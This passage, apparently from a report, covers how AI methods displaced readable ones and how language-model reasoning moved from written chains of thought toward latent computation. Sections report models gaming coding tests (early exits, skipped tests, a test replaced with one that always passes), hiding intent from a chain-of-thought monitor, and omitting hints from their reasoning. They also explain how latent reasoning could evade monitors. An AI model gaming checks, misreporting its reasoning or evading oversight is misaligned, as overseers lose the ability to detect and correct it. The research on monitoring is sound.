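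Record-breaking weather is an exception. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested three AI models on weather from 2020, a year outside their training data. Over the whole year, most beat ECMWF's physics model on temperature and all beat it on wind. The researchers then selected the places and times that had broken the local record for that month since 1979. These included 162,751 cases of heat, with a single heatwave counted once for every place and time it affected. The physics model was more accurate on the record-breaking cases for heat, cold and wind at nearly every forecast length.

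The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the previous record, as if their predictions were loosely capped. This matters for public warnings because unprecedented heat does the most damage where nobody has prepared for it. But the finding may not hold for newer models. The tested models each produce a single forecast, and Physics World reports that the same team has begun testing models that produce a range of forecasts.

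The networks still depend on physics-based models. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) explains that most such models learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, and from its more recent analyses. A physics model helped to produce both, and AIFS also starts each forecast from a physics-based analysis. ECMWF therefore still has to run its physics model, and the thousandfold saving applies only to the forecast itself.

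That dependence may not be permanent. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (November 2026) described a prototype that learns from observations alone. It takes in the latest 30 hours of readings from satellites, weather stations, ships and aircraft, and can issue a forecast within minutes of new data arriving. So far it uses only some of the available observations. It skips the analysis, the one hand-over that AIFS had kept, and instead holds its estimate of the current weather in internal numbers. Researchers have begun to adapt older tools to examine such networks. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) applies a method from physics-based forecasting to an earlier network of this type, to estimate how much different observations affected the forecast error.

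### The four cases compared

| | How readable the old method was | What the new method saved | What drove the change | What slowed or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | Engineers could read and edit phrase entries, but not easily follow the choice of a whole sentence | Much hand-built code; running cost rose | Accuracy | Running cost, until better chips and rounding reduced it |
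| Stockfish | Anyone could browse the score term by term | Upkeep of a quarter of the code; each position took longer to search | Playing strength for adoption, upkeep for the final removal | Little, beyond objections from some users |
| Driving software | Engineers could read the planning code and the list of objects | Over 300,000 lines of code at Tesla; effect on running cost unclear | Driving quality and ease of development, by Tesla's account | Developers who wanted to check decisions against explicit rules |
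| Weather forecasting | Specialists could trace errors to physical processes | Nearly all the energy and much of the time per forecast | Both accuracy and running cost | Record-breaking extremes, coarser grids, and the need for physics-based data |

Weather forecasting was the only case where the opaque method clearly took less computation to run. Developers accepted slower computation in translation and chess because the results were better.

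### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), offered a general explanation for such changes in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He argued from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the same amount of computing. If that were true, building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. Doing so helps at first and is satisfying. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and methods that can use any amount of it, chiefly search and learning, eventually overtake the hand-built ones. Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

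The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that people had moved human knowledge into the design of the networks, not eliminated it. For instance, people devised the structure that lets vision networks recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture. Stockfish's threat inputs and Google's penalty for skipped words fit this argument. Brooks also doubted that computing would keep getting cheaper at the old rate.

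Another objection came from the machine learning researcher Max Welling, who argued that learning needs data as well as computing. Where examples are scarce, a model of how the world works can make up for the missing data. This applies to the record-breaking weather, because more computing does not give a network examples of heat that has never happened.

Sutton's argument is also about performance, and it does not imply that the winning method must be opaque. One of his examples was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It won through an enormous search, but it scored positions using features that people had chosen and could name.

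### Hooker's hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) questions whether the best general method wins in the end, as Sutton's argument implies. Hooker argues that an idea can win because it suits the hardware and software available at the time, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks lost for decades because computers were poor at doing many multiplications at once. They began to win after companies had developed graphics processors, which were designed for video games but were also good at this kind of calculation. The 2012 ImageNet winner was trained on two of these processors. Hooker warns that specialised chips now make it increasingly expensive to pursue ideas that do not fit them.

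On this view, some readable methods may have lost because nobody built hardware suited to them. Graphics processors work best when they do the same arithmetic on many cases at once, but a long list of if-then rules sends different cases down different paths.

But companies also build hardware for methods that have already succeeded. Google began work on the TPU after calculating in 2013 that if its users spoke to voice search for three minutes a day, the neural networks that processed their speech would double its need for computing. The networks were already good enough to justify the chip. It is also hard to test how a method would have done on different machines, so almost any failure could be blamed on bad luck with hardware.

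Stockfish offers a rare partial test of hardware's role, because its network had to compete on ordinary processors, which strongly favored the hand-written formula. The network won despite searching only about half as many positions, which is difficult to explain by hardware alone. However, it was small and designed around what those processors do well. Leela Chess Zero's much larger network usually runs on graphics processors, and by Copeland's figures it examined about 500 times fewer positions per second than Stockfish.

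## The return of readable steps: written reasoning in language models, 2021 to 2025

Between 2021 and 2025, competition among developers made it more common for language models to write out intermediate steps in ordinary words. Writing these steps made the models better at mathematics and programming, although every extra word took more computing. As with Google's translation network and Stockfish's evaluation network, developers accepted slower computation for better results, but this time the slower method was also more readable.

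### Scratchpads and worked examples

Early large language models wrote fluent prose but struggled with arithmetic. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had trouble adding numbers of more than three digits. In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye, Andreassen and colleagues trained smaller models to write the steps of long addition in a "scratchpad" before giving the answer. For 29 + 57, the model wrote that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86.

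The models were trained to add numbers of up to eight digits. On sums with nine or ten digits, the models that answered directly failed completely, while those with a scratchpad solved some, and larger ones solved more. Models trained with a scratchpad and then retrained to answer directly did no better than models that had never used one, so the benefit came from writing the steps while answering, not from having more to learn from during training.

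Scratchpads did not always help. After training on 374 small Python problems, a model that predicted the programs' results directly got 10% of the test tasks right, while one that wrote out each step in a scratchpad got 5%. The second model reached 27% only after training on far more example programs.

Soon afterwards, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed how to get models to write such steps without retraining them. The prompt included eight example problems with the reasoning written out. PaLM, Google's largest model at the time, solved 17.9% of the school word problems in the GSM8K test when the examples gave only answers, and 56.9% when they included the reasoning. Most models with fewer than 10 billion weights did worse when the examples included reasoning, because the reasoning they wrote was fluent but illogical.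 PaLM's 56.9% was a record in 2022, but by September 2024 OpenAI considered GSM8K too easy to tell leading models apart.

Wei and colleagues also tried replacing the reasoning with a row of dots, and putting it after the answer. Neither worked better than asking for the answer alone. They said one attraction of the method was that it gave "an interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, but cautioned that the written reasoning does not fully describe the computation. They warned that models large enough to benefit were expensive to run.

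### Why writing steps down helps

A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so each forward pass has room for only so many steps in a row. Suppose the task is to start with 12, square it, add 1, keep the last two digits, and repeat until there have been six rounds:

12 → 45 → 26 → 77 → 30 → 1 → 2

Each number depends on the one before, so a network cannot save time by working on several rounds at once. If its layers have room for two rounds per pass and it has to answer immediately, it gets only as far as 26. If it can write, it writes 26, starts the next pass from there, writes 30, and reaches 2 on the third pass. (A network could memorise the answers for all 100 two-digit starting numbers, but not for fifty-digit ones.)

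The text in this example contains 26, 30 and 2 but leaves out 45, 77 and 1, which the network computed inside its layers. A reader can still check the result by redoing the missing rounds. A network with room for four rounds per pass would need to write only the number 30 before the answer, so deeper networks can leave out more.

Experiments on two artificial tasks in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) support this view. The written tokens stored intermediate values much as variables do in a program, but the researchers tested only one small model and could not prove that the result holds generally.

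In theory, the benefit of written steps depends on their number. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a model writing *t* tokens can imitate *t* steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The table gives their results for an input of *n* tokens and the earlier result for a model that answers immediately.

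| Tokens written before the answer | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰, the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, however long the input |
| Proportional to log *n* | At most the problems a computer can solve with memory proportional to log *n* |
| Proportional to *n* | Anything a finite-state machine can, and possibly more |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly P, the problems a computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of *n* |

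A *finite-state machine* reads its input one item at a time and remembers only which of a fixed set of states it is in. Such a machine can track five cups through a long series of shuffles, using the 120 possible orders of the cups as its states. If a widely believed conjecture about circuits is true, no Transformer can do this for arbitrarily long series without writing anything, but one can if it writes down the new order after each shuffle.

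Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a similar result under stricter limits on numerical precision. They also trained small networks on shuffling and repeated squaring, and found that a few layers were enough when the networks wrote out their steps, while networks that did not needed many layers or failed altogether.

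These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, and Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs assume a slightly idealised Transformer. The theorems also do not require the tokens to be readable, since a private code could record the order of the cups as well as English could.

Some tokens help a model without recording any intermediate results. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that models could learn, with suitable training, to use filler tokens to solve certain problems whose parts can be solved in parallel. Wei and colleagues had found no benefit from dots, but they had prompted their models without training them to use dots. Filler gives a network more room for parallel work, but it could not help with the six rounds of squaring, because a dot does not carry a result forward to the next pass.

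### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

Companies then began training models to produce long chains of thought without worked examples in the prompt. OpenAI announced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, while the company's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. The models were also trained differently, so the written steps may not account for the whole gain. But o1's accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI let it reason for longer, which suggests that the steps account for much of it.

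In January 2025 DeepSeek published a method for training such models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, which learned by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. It made 16 attempts at each problem and earned a reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places. The training program then compared each attempt's reward *r* with the rewards of the whole group:

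advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

If all 16 attempts follow the format and four are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to produce the text of the correct attempts and less likely to produce the text of the wrong ones. R1-Zero's score on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its reasoning grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens per problem, although the model was not rewarded for length.

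Both companies' scores are now only of historical interest, but they set the direction of the industry. Customers got better answers, and the companies had to pay for the extra computing. If a direct answer takes 10 tokens and a reasoned one takes 2,000, the reasoned answer needs 200 times as many passes through the model. Developers therefore had a strong reason to seek the same accuracy with fewer written tokens.

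### Why people can read the text

DeepSeek's main reward for R1-Zero depended on the final answer, so gibberish that led to the right number would have received the same reward as readable reasoning. The text was mostly readable because the model had first been trained to predict the next token in an enormous amount of human writing. When trial-and-error training starts, such a model is already much more likely to produce ordinary sentences than a private code. Korbak and colleagues call this tendency a "natural language prior".

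Baker, Huizinga and colleagues explain in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* why plain language in a model's reasoning can survive further training. The model's predictions are based on human writing, so after a sentence like "This seems hard, let me try to skip some of the unit tests", code that skips the tests is more likely to follow than an honest fix. Plain language therefore steers the model's later output effectively, and when that output earns a reward, training reinforces the plain language too.

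This favors plain language at first but does not guarantee it. R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek slightly penalized the model for departing from a reference copy, but replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so small changes could accumulate. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first trained on thousands of readable examples and added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced performance.

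Developers can also make written reasoning less informative by trying to improve it. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever a second model, the monitor, found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. The first model cheated somewhat less, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. In one example from OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), the reasoning began "Nothing problematic here" and discussed possible causes of a fault. The model then replaced the failing test with one that always passes. The monitor read only the reasoning, and one that also checked the code might have noticed the change.

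### Catching a model that cheats

OpenAI had set up its monitor while training what was then its most advanced model. The model had to add features to computer programs so that all the tests passed. It discovered two tricks that worked almost everywhere. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip them. Baker and colleagues had an older model, GPT-4o, look for cheating, once with access only to the newer model's actions and final output, and once with its chain of thought as well.

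| | Actions and output only | With the chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Early exits caught | 40% | 93% |
| Skipped tests caught | 80% | 97% |
| Both tricks together | 60% | 95% |
| Share of alarms that involved either trick | 81% | 77% |

The last row understates the accuracy of both monitors because it counts alarms about any other kind of cheating as false alarms. The monitor that could read the reasoning found other kinds, including a case where the model recovered the reference solution from files that the developers had forgotten to delete.

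The experiment is good evidence that written reasoning was useful to a developer in practice, since it took place during a real training run and a weaker model could read the reasoning. But the researchers could calculate these percentages only because a simple text search finds both tricks once you know what to look for. Nobody knows how much cheating both monitors missed. OpenAI's staff also noticed the early exits at about the same time as the monitor flagged them, so the monitor saved little time on the most widespread trick.

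### When the reasoning leaves something out

A chain of thought can be readable and still omit what decided the answer. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, for example that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. In cases where the model used the hint, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. When the hints included information that the model had supposedly obtained through unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

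The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than the ones that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Anthropic also trained a model on questions where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and following it earned a reward. The model learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most versions of the test it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Often it wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead.

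The percentages depend heavily on the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the exercise with R1 and found that it acknowledged 74.8% of the hints that influenced it. The study attributes the difference from the first test to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model since then, and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mentioned influences on their answers significantly more often than models without that training, and suggested that rewarding correct answers encourages this. Anthropic's results only partly support this suggestion. Further training on hard mathematics and programming problems at first made Claude mention hints more often, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

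The gap between OpenAI's 95% and Anthropic's 25% may partly reflect how much reasoning the tasks required. Korbak and colleagues distinguish reasoning that a model has to write down, because the task needs more sequential steps than its layers can perform, from reasoning that it tends to write down without needing to. Copying a hinted answer takes almost no steps, so a model can do it without writing about it, and Anthropic acknowledged that its questions were not hard enough to require written reasoning. Finding a way around a program's tests usually takes some planning. Monitoring is therefore probably more reliable for elaborate misbehaviour than for simple misbehaviour, although neither experiment tested that directly.

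### Who could read the reasoning

When OpenAI announced o1, it gave several reasons for showing customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. It wanted to monitor the reasoning, so it did not want to train the model to make that reasoning presentable, and the raw text might therefore be unfit for customers to see. It also cited the user experience and "competitive advantage". As the reasoning improved, a company could lose more by letting rivals train on it.

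In 2025 Google replaced the raw text of its Gemini models' reasoning with summaries in AI Studio, its developer console. It was already withholding the raw text from customers' programs. In a thread on Google's forum called *Massive Regression*, developers complained that they could no longer find the faults in their prompts. Google's staff conceded that the summaries lacked the necessary depth, and one wrote that access to the raw text might eventually become a critical requirement for all AI systems. Google also offered an encrypted version of the reasoning, which a customer's program could pass back to the model in a later turn but could not read.

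Google's replies did not cite copying as the reason. That explanation came from a VentureBeat article, which quoted the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati on how a competitor could use the text for distillation. He also suggested, more cynically, that OpenAI kept its models' reasoning secret because customers would have noticed how incoherent it was. He said R1 produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" to solve a simple planning problem. He could make that comparison because DeepSeek had published R1's weights, so anyone with enough computing power could run the model and read everything it wrote.

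## Reasoning without text: how it works and what it saves

Written reasoning takes a lot of computation because every token requires a full pass through the model. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) point out that most tokens in a chain of thought only make the text read fluently. Researchers have therefore built models that carry out some or all of their intermediate steps in internal numbers instead of text. On a few narrow tasks, this made the models about ten times cheaper to run with almost no loss of accuracy. On school mathematics, it has usually made them somewhat less accurate. Nearly all the published tests used small models.

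### What a token leaves out

At the end of a forward pass, the last layer produces a long list of numbers called the *hidden state*. The model converts this list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one token. Only that token goes back to the first layer for the next pass.

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most log₂ 200,000 ≈ 17.6 bits. A hidden state of 8,000 numbers, at 16 bits each, can hold up to 128,000 bits, or about 7,300 times as much. These are upper limits, not measurements of what a model uses. Many slightly different hidden states may lead to the same next step, so much of the hidden state's capacity may be redundant.

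Besides the token, the model keeps numbers from its layers for later passes to look up. But Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that a result stored at layer 20 is available only to the layers above it, so it can get back to the early layers only as a written token.

### Removing the written steps gradually

The simplest way to save tokens is to keep the network's design and train the model to stop writing out its working, as Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) did in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. For 12 × 34, for example, their model first learned to write 48 + 360 and then the answer, 408. They then deleted the start of the working from the training examples, trained the model further, and repeated both steps until only the question and answer remained.

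With this training, GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million weights, multiplied two nine-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time. It never succeeded when trained only on questions and answers. The model ran 11 times as fast when it skipped the roughly 246 tokens of working.

The results on the GSM8K school word problems were weaker. After the gradual training, Mistral 7B solved 51% without written steps, compared with 38% after training on answers alone and 68% with written steps. Phi-3 hardly benefited from the gradual training. It solved 31%, compared with 28% after training on answers alone and 74% with written steps.

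All the hidden steps have to fit into the layers of a few forward passes, which limits how many written steps a model can skip. GPT-2 Small could not skip all of them for eleven-digit multiplication. A version that skipped only some got over 70% of answers right and ran four times as fast as one that wrote out every step.

### Feeding the hidden state back

Hao and colleagues, at Meta, got around that limit with a design called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". A marker after the question switches the model into a latent mode, in which the last layer's hidden state is fed back into the first layer as the next input, instead of being used to pick a token. After a set number of these passes, another marker switches the model back to writing. Each latent step runs through all the layers, as a written token would.

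The researchers again began with written reasoning and replaced one more step of it with latent reasoning at each stage of training. The model needed the readable reasoning to learn from. When they skipped the stages and trained GPT-2 on the fully latent version from the start, it solved only 14.4% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 16.5% for a model trained without any reasoning.

| Method and model | Task | Accuracy with written steps | Accuracy without | What it saved |
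|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual removal, GPT-2 Small | Nine-digit multiplication | 100% | 99% | 11 times as fast |
| Gradual removal, Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 68% | 51% | About 24 tokens of working per problem |
| Coconut, GPT-2 | GSM8K | 42.9% | 34.1% | 25.0 tokens cut to 8.2 |
| Coconut, GPT-2 | ProntoQA | 98.8% | 99.8% | 92.5 tokens cut to 9.0 |
| Coconut, GPT-2 | ProsQA | 77.5% | 97.0% | 49.4 tokens cut to 14.2 |

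Coconut's token counts include its latent steps. ProntoQA and ProsQA are logic tests about invented categories, with statements such as "every yumpus is a rempus". ProsQA has many dead ends, so looking ahead helps.

Hao and colleagues attribute the ProsQA result to the hidden state's ability to represent several options at once. In one example, the model had four categories to choose from for its first step. When the researchers made it write after one latent step, the most probable category had a probability of only 33%. After two latent steps, the model gave 87% to a category reached through a different one of the four. A model reasoning in text would have had to choose one of the four at the first step.

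One of the paper's comparisons weakens this explanation. The same model, given the same gradual training but with a meaningless pause token in place of the latent steps, still scored 96.6% on ProsQA, so most of the gain there seems to have come from the training. The pause version reached only 24.1% on GSM8K, which is better evidence that the hidden states carried useful results forward.

### Running the same layers again

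Recurrent depth adds computation inside each pass. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion weights, on 800 billion tokens. Two layers process the input, a block of four layers runs repeatedly, and two more layers produce the output. With 32 rounds, each token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight.

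Huginn's training requires no special examples of reasoning, and a user can run the model for more rounds on harder questions. Its scores on reasoning tests rose with more rounds, up to a computing load equal to that of an ordinary model with 50 billion weights. Huginn therefore uses less memory than a larger model because it has fewer weights to store, but the extra rounds still require computation.

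*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found that running Huginn through more loops did not replace written steps. On GSM8K, the model scored significantly higher when it wrote out its reasoning (24.9% and 38.1% on two measures) than when it had to rely on its loops. The paper also examined the model's internal numbers during arithmetic and found little sign of an orderly hidden chain of steps, though it could not rule one out.

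Later looped models did better. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) reported that models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion weights. But four passes through 2.6 billion weights take about as much computation as one pass through 10.4 billion, so most of the saving is again in memory. The technique became widely known in September 2026 through rumours about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Raschka (2026) discussed in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

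### Keeping the text and adding a hidden channel

The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues still writes a token at every step, but the next pass also receives the hidden state. The two combine as follows:

next input = (*W*ₕ *h*) × σ(*W*ₑ *e*)

Here *h* is the hidden state, *e* is the list of numbers that represents the chosen token, and the two *W*s are tables of learned weights. The function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. Multiplying number by number lets the token control how much each number in the hidden state is scaled. This adds less than 1% to the computation in a pass.

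The researchers trained models with a billion weights. The table shows scores for a version that processes the prompt twice, measured after further training to follow instructions.

| Test | Ordinary model, 400 billion tokens | Full-bandwidth model, 400 billion tokens | Ordinary model, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4% | 73.1% | 70.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 46.4% | 48.8% | 47.4% |
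| HumanEval (programming) | 44.9% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 40.3% | 42.3% | 41.9% |

In three of the four tests, the new model beat an ordinary one trained on two and a half times as much text. Wang and colleagues estimate a smaller overall benefit, equivalent to training on roughly one and a half times as much text. Training this version took one and a half times as much computing per token, so on their estimate the design saves training text but not training computation. A company would gain mainly from better answers at almost the same running cost.

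The model also tended to write shorter reasoning on mathematics problems. This effect shrank after instruction training, perhaps because the worked examples came from ordinary models that wrote out all their reasoning. The researchers suggest that training the model on its own reasoning might keep the text short, but have not tried it.

Other groups published similar designs within months. *T²MLR* (2026), for example, describes a model that feeds a hidden state from a middle layer back into an earlier middle layer. Wang and colleagues see no reason why one variant should beat the others and say it is unclear which works best at large scale.

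### When it pays

If a model runs its whole network *r* times for each token, every token costs *r* times as much computation. Suppose an ordinary model of the same size writes *N* tokens and the looped one writes *M*. At equal accuracy, the looped model is cheaper only if

*r* × *M* < *N*

A looped network that runs four loops per token uses less computation than an unlooped network of the same size only if it replaces 2,000 tokens with fewer than 500. If the looped network is half the size, each loop takes half the computation, so the limit rises to 1,000 tokens.

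Prompts make the condition harder to meet, because the looped model also has to process them *r* times. Suppose the prompt has 3,000 tokens and the ordinary model writes 2,000, for a total of 5,000. With two loops, a network of the same size does the equivalent of 6,000 tokens of computation on the prompt alone, which is already more than the ordinary model's total. In practice, prompt tokens take less time each than written ones because the hardware can process them in parallel, and companies can reuse the stored results for a repeated prompt.

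Coconut and the full-bandwidth transformer can save computation much more easily. A latent step in Coconut takes about as much computation as a written token, so using fewer steps saves computation if accuracy doesn't drop. The full-bandwidth transformer needs to shorten its output by only about 1% for a net saving.

Looping also takes extra time and memory. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that the rounds have to run one after another and standard software stores a separate set of numbers for each round. Four loops therefore need four times as much of this working memory as one, which can cancel out the memory saved by having fewer weights. But engineers can reduce this overhead. *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports ways of running Huginn that generated text about five to seven times as fast with no loss of accuracy.

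The technical safety people in the informal poll guessed that latent reasoning might eventually bring a tenfold gain in efficiency. In the experiments above, savings of that size appeared only in long multiplication and ProntoQA, whose steps are short and regular. On GSM8K, Coconut cut the token count threefold and lost nearly nine percentage points of accuracy.

### What has held these designs back

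The main obstacle has been training. An ordinary Transformer has the whole text during training, so it can process every position at once. If each position also needs the final layer's output from the previous position, the computer has to process the text in order. A text of 8,192 tokens then takes 8,192 sequential passes, and most of the hardware sits idle.

Wang and colleagues avoided this with a few parallel passes over the whole text. They ran the first pass as usual, shifted each hidden state one position to the right, combined it with the token there, and ran all the positions again. After three passes, a hidden state can influence inputs up to two positions later. But the model has to keep using the feedback for hundreds or thousands of tokens, so small errors could build up.

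In their tests, errors built up when training included at most two passes. Using three passes for 3% of the training batches kept the model stable, even over a thousand rounds of feedback. The researchers don't know exactly why three passes are enough, and training sometimes failed when they tried to cut computation further. They reduced computation by training ordinarily for the first three-quarters of the run and adding the extra passes only near the end.

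Two other groups found different ways to keep training parallel. *Maglev* (2026) uses a second network to prepare all the hidden states in one pass, so that the main network can learn from them in another. Its developers discard the second network after training. *The Temporal Residual* (2026) describes how to use six passes to add feedback to an already trained model. Models trained with too few passes did well at that number of passes but got worse when the feedback continued beyond it. If this method works for the largest models, a company could adopt latent feedback without training a new model from scratch.

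Feedback models are also harder to train by reward, because developers often need to calculate how likely the current model is to produce text that an earlier version wrote. An ordinary model can do this for all the tokens in one pass, but a feedback model has to reconstruct its hidden states one after another. Wang and colleagues showed that a few parallel passes approximate the result well, but they did not train a model by reward this way. Their design also cannot yet predict several tokens at once, which developers do to speed up ordinary models.

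The largest model in their experiments had a billion weights, far fewer than a leading commercial model. The researchers expect the last hidden state to be more valuable to larger models, because those have more layers. But larger models might also need feedback less, because they can do more in one pass. In *Hidden Decoding at Scale*, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a different method as practical for the largest models. It adds hidden computation by lengthening the sequence that the model processes. Companies may also have run large unpublished experiments.

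### Measuring the unwritten part

Researchers can compare such designs by their opaque serial depth. To define it, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a model as a circuit of simple operations and mark the points that people can read, such as the tokens. The depth is the longest path between marked points in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same thing. Without the limit on size, a table listing the answer to every possible input would count as a very shallow circuit. Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so researchers calculate an upper limit from a circuit they can write down.

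| Design | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | In proportion to the number of layers, and very slowly with the length of the text |
| Network with recurrent layers | In proportion to the number of layers plus the length of the text |
| Latent chain of thought | Depth of one pass multiplied by the number of latent steps |
| Unreadable memory kept between conversations | Without limit |

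The answer depends heavily on which points count as readable. In work that first appeared in September 2026, Sheffield and colleagues, of the research organisation Redwood Research, proposed that a point should count only if it meets three conditions:

1. The model learned to produce material that people understand at that point, such as text, code or images, during its initial training.
2. Nobody has since added outputs without such a meaning. This excludes Coconut's latent steps, the hidden channel of a full-bandwidth transformer, and invented tokens.
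3. Nobody has modified the model to treat the outputs as another kind of data, for example by using English words as a code for its activations.

They add that training must not send corrections backwards through the tokens as if they were adjustable numbers, since that could gradually turn the tokens into a private code. They allow ordinary reward training even if it makes the text hard to understand, so a model with a garbled chain of thought can still have low depth.

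For an ordinary Transformer with *L* layers, a hidden state of *d* numbers and a text of *S* tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give this approximation, with the logarithms rounded up:

depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

The smallest Gemma 3 model they examined has 26 layers, 1,152 numbers in its hidden state and room for 32,768 tokens, which gives a limit of 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976 steps. Counting layer by layer gives a slightly lower limit. The 22 layers whose attention covers only 512 tokens contribute 73 steps each, the four that cover the whole text contribute 79 each, and choosing the output token takes 32, for a total of 1,954. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had calculated 4,490 for the same model because each of their steps could include less work, so depths are comparable only when they are calculated by the same rules.

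Sheffield and colleagues found no depth above 17,000 in open-weight models that reason in writing. Based on past trends, they expect the depth of ordinary models to double only every three or four years. Running the whole network twice per token would double it immediately, and latent feedback could raise it much further. By their formula, one pass of the billion-weight model that Wang and colleagues built has a depth of about 1,780. If that model writes 2,000 tokens, its hidden channel forms a path of about 3.6 million steps, roughly 200 times the highest depth found in the open-weight models.

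Depth limits how much sequential reasoning a model could do without writing, but it does not measure how much the model does, so it can mislead in both directions. About 12,200 steps of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth come from a repeated calculation that balances small tables of 16 numbers. This calculation uses no learned weights, so it could hardly contain hidden planning, and Sheffield and colleagues call counting it a flaw in their definition. Conversely, training a model to drop its written steps, as Deng and colleagues did, removes the text without raising the depth.

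### Is latent reasoning harder to monitor?

An observer may still be able to recover some of a model's reasoning without the text. On some mathematics problems, Hao and colleagues converted Coconut's first latent step into words and often found intermediate results of the calculation. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested more systematically whether monitors could detect a model relying on a hint.

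The researchers gave small models questions with and without a hint, a remark from the user suggesting the correct answer. A monitor saw only the run with the hint and had to judge whether the hint had changed the model's answer. All the models were built from the same model, which had a billion weights. One wrote out its reasoning, and two used latent steps in designs called CODI and SIM-CoT. The researchers had trained them all to follow hints, because some hardly did so at first.

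The most reliable monitor overall was a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the numbers a model computes internally as it answers. The table gives the probe's approximate AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The new questions came from datasets that neither the models nor the probes had trained on.

| Model | Mathematics | New mathematics | Everyday reasoning | New everyday reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
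| Written reasoning | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

In mathematics, a monitor that read the written reasoning did about as well as the probe. When the hint had changed the answer, it contradicted the last step of the written reasoning 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. A monitor that read a rough translation of the latent steps did nearly as well. On everyday reasoning, the model could usually write a plausible argument for the hinted answer, so its text showed little sign of the hint's influence, and the translated latent steps were mostly unreadable.

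Ferreira and colleagues conclude that, in their tests, monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written out. But a probe needs labelled examples of the behaviour it should detect, and SIM-CoT's probe was almost useless on new everyday questions. An outside examiner who sees only the model's output could not use a probe. Reading a chain of thought can also reveal behaviour the reader was not looking for, as when OpenAI's monitor found a model using a leaked solution.

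The study did not include large models or models with recurrent depth. Following a hint takes very few steps in a row, so the tests do not show whether a probe could detect a long plan that a model worked out entirely in its hidden states.

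## Shorter written reasoning and the measured price of keeping it readable

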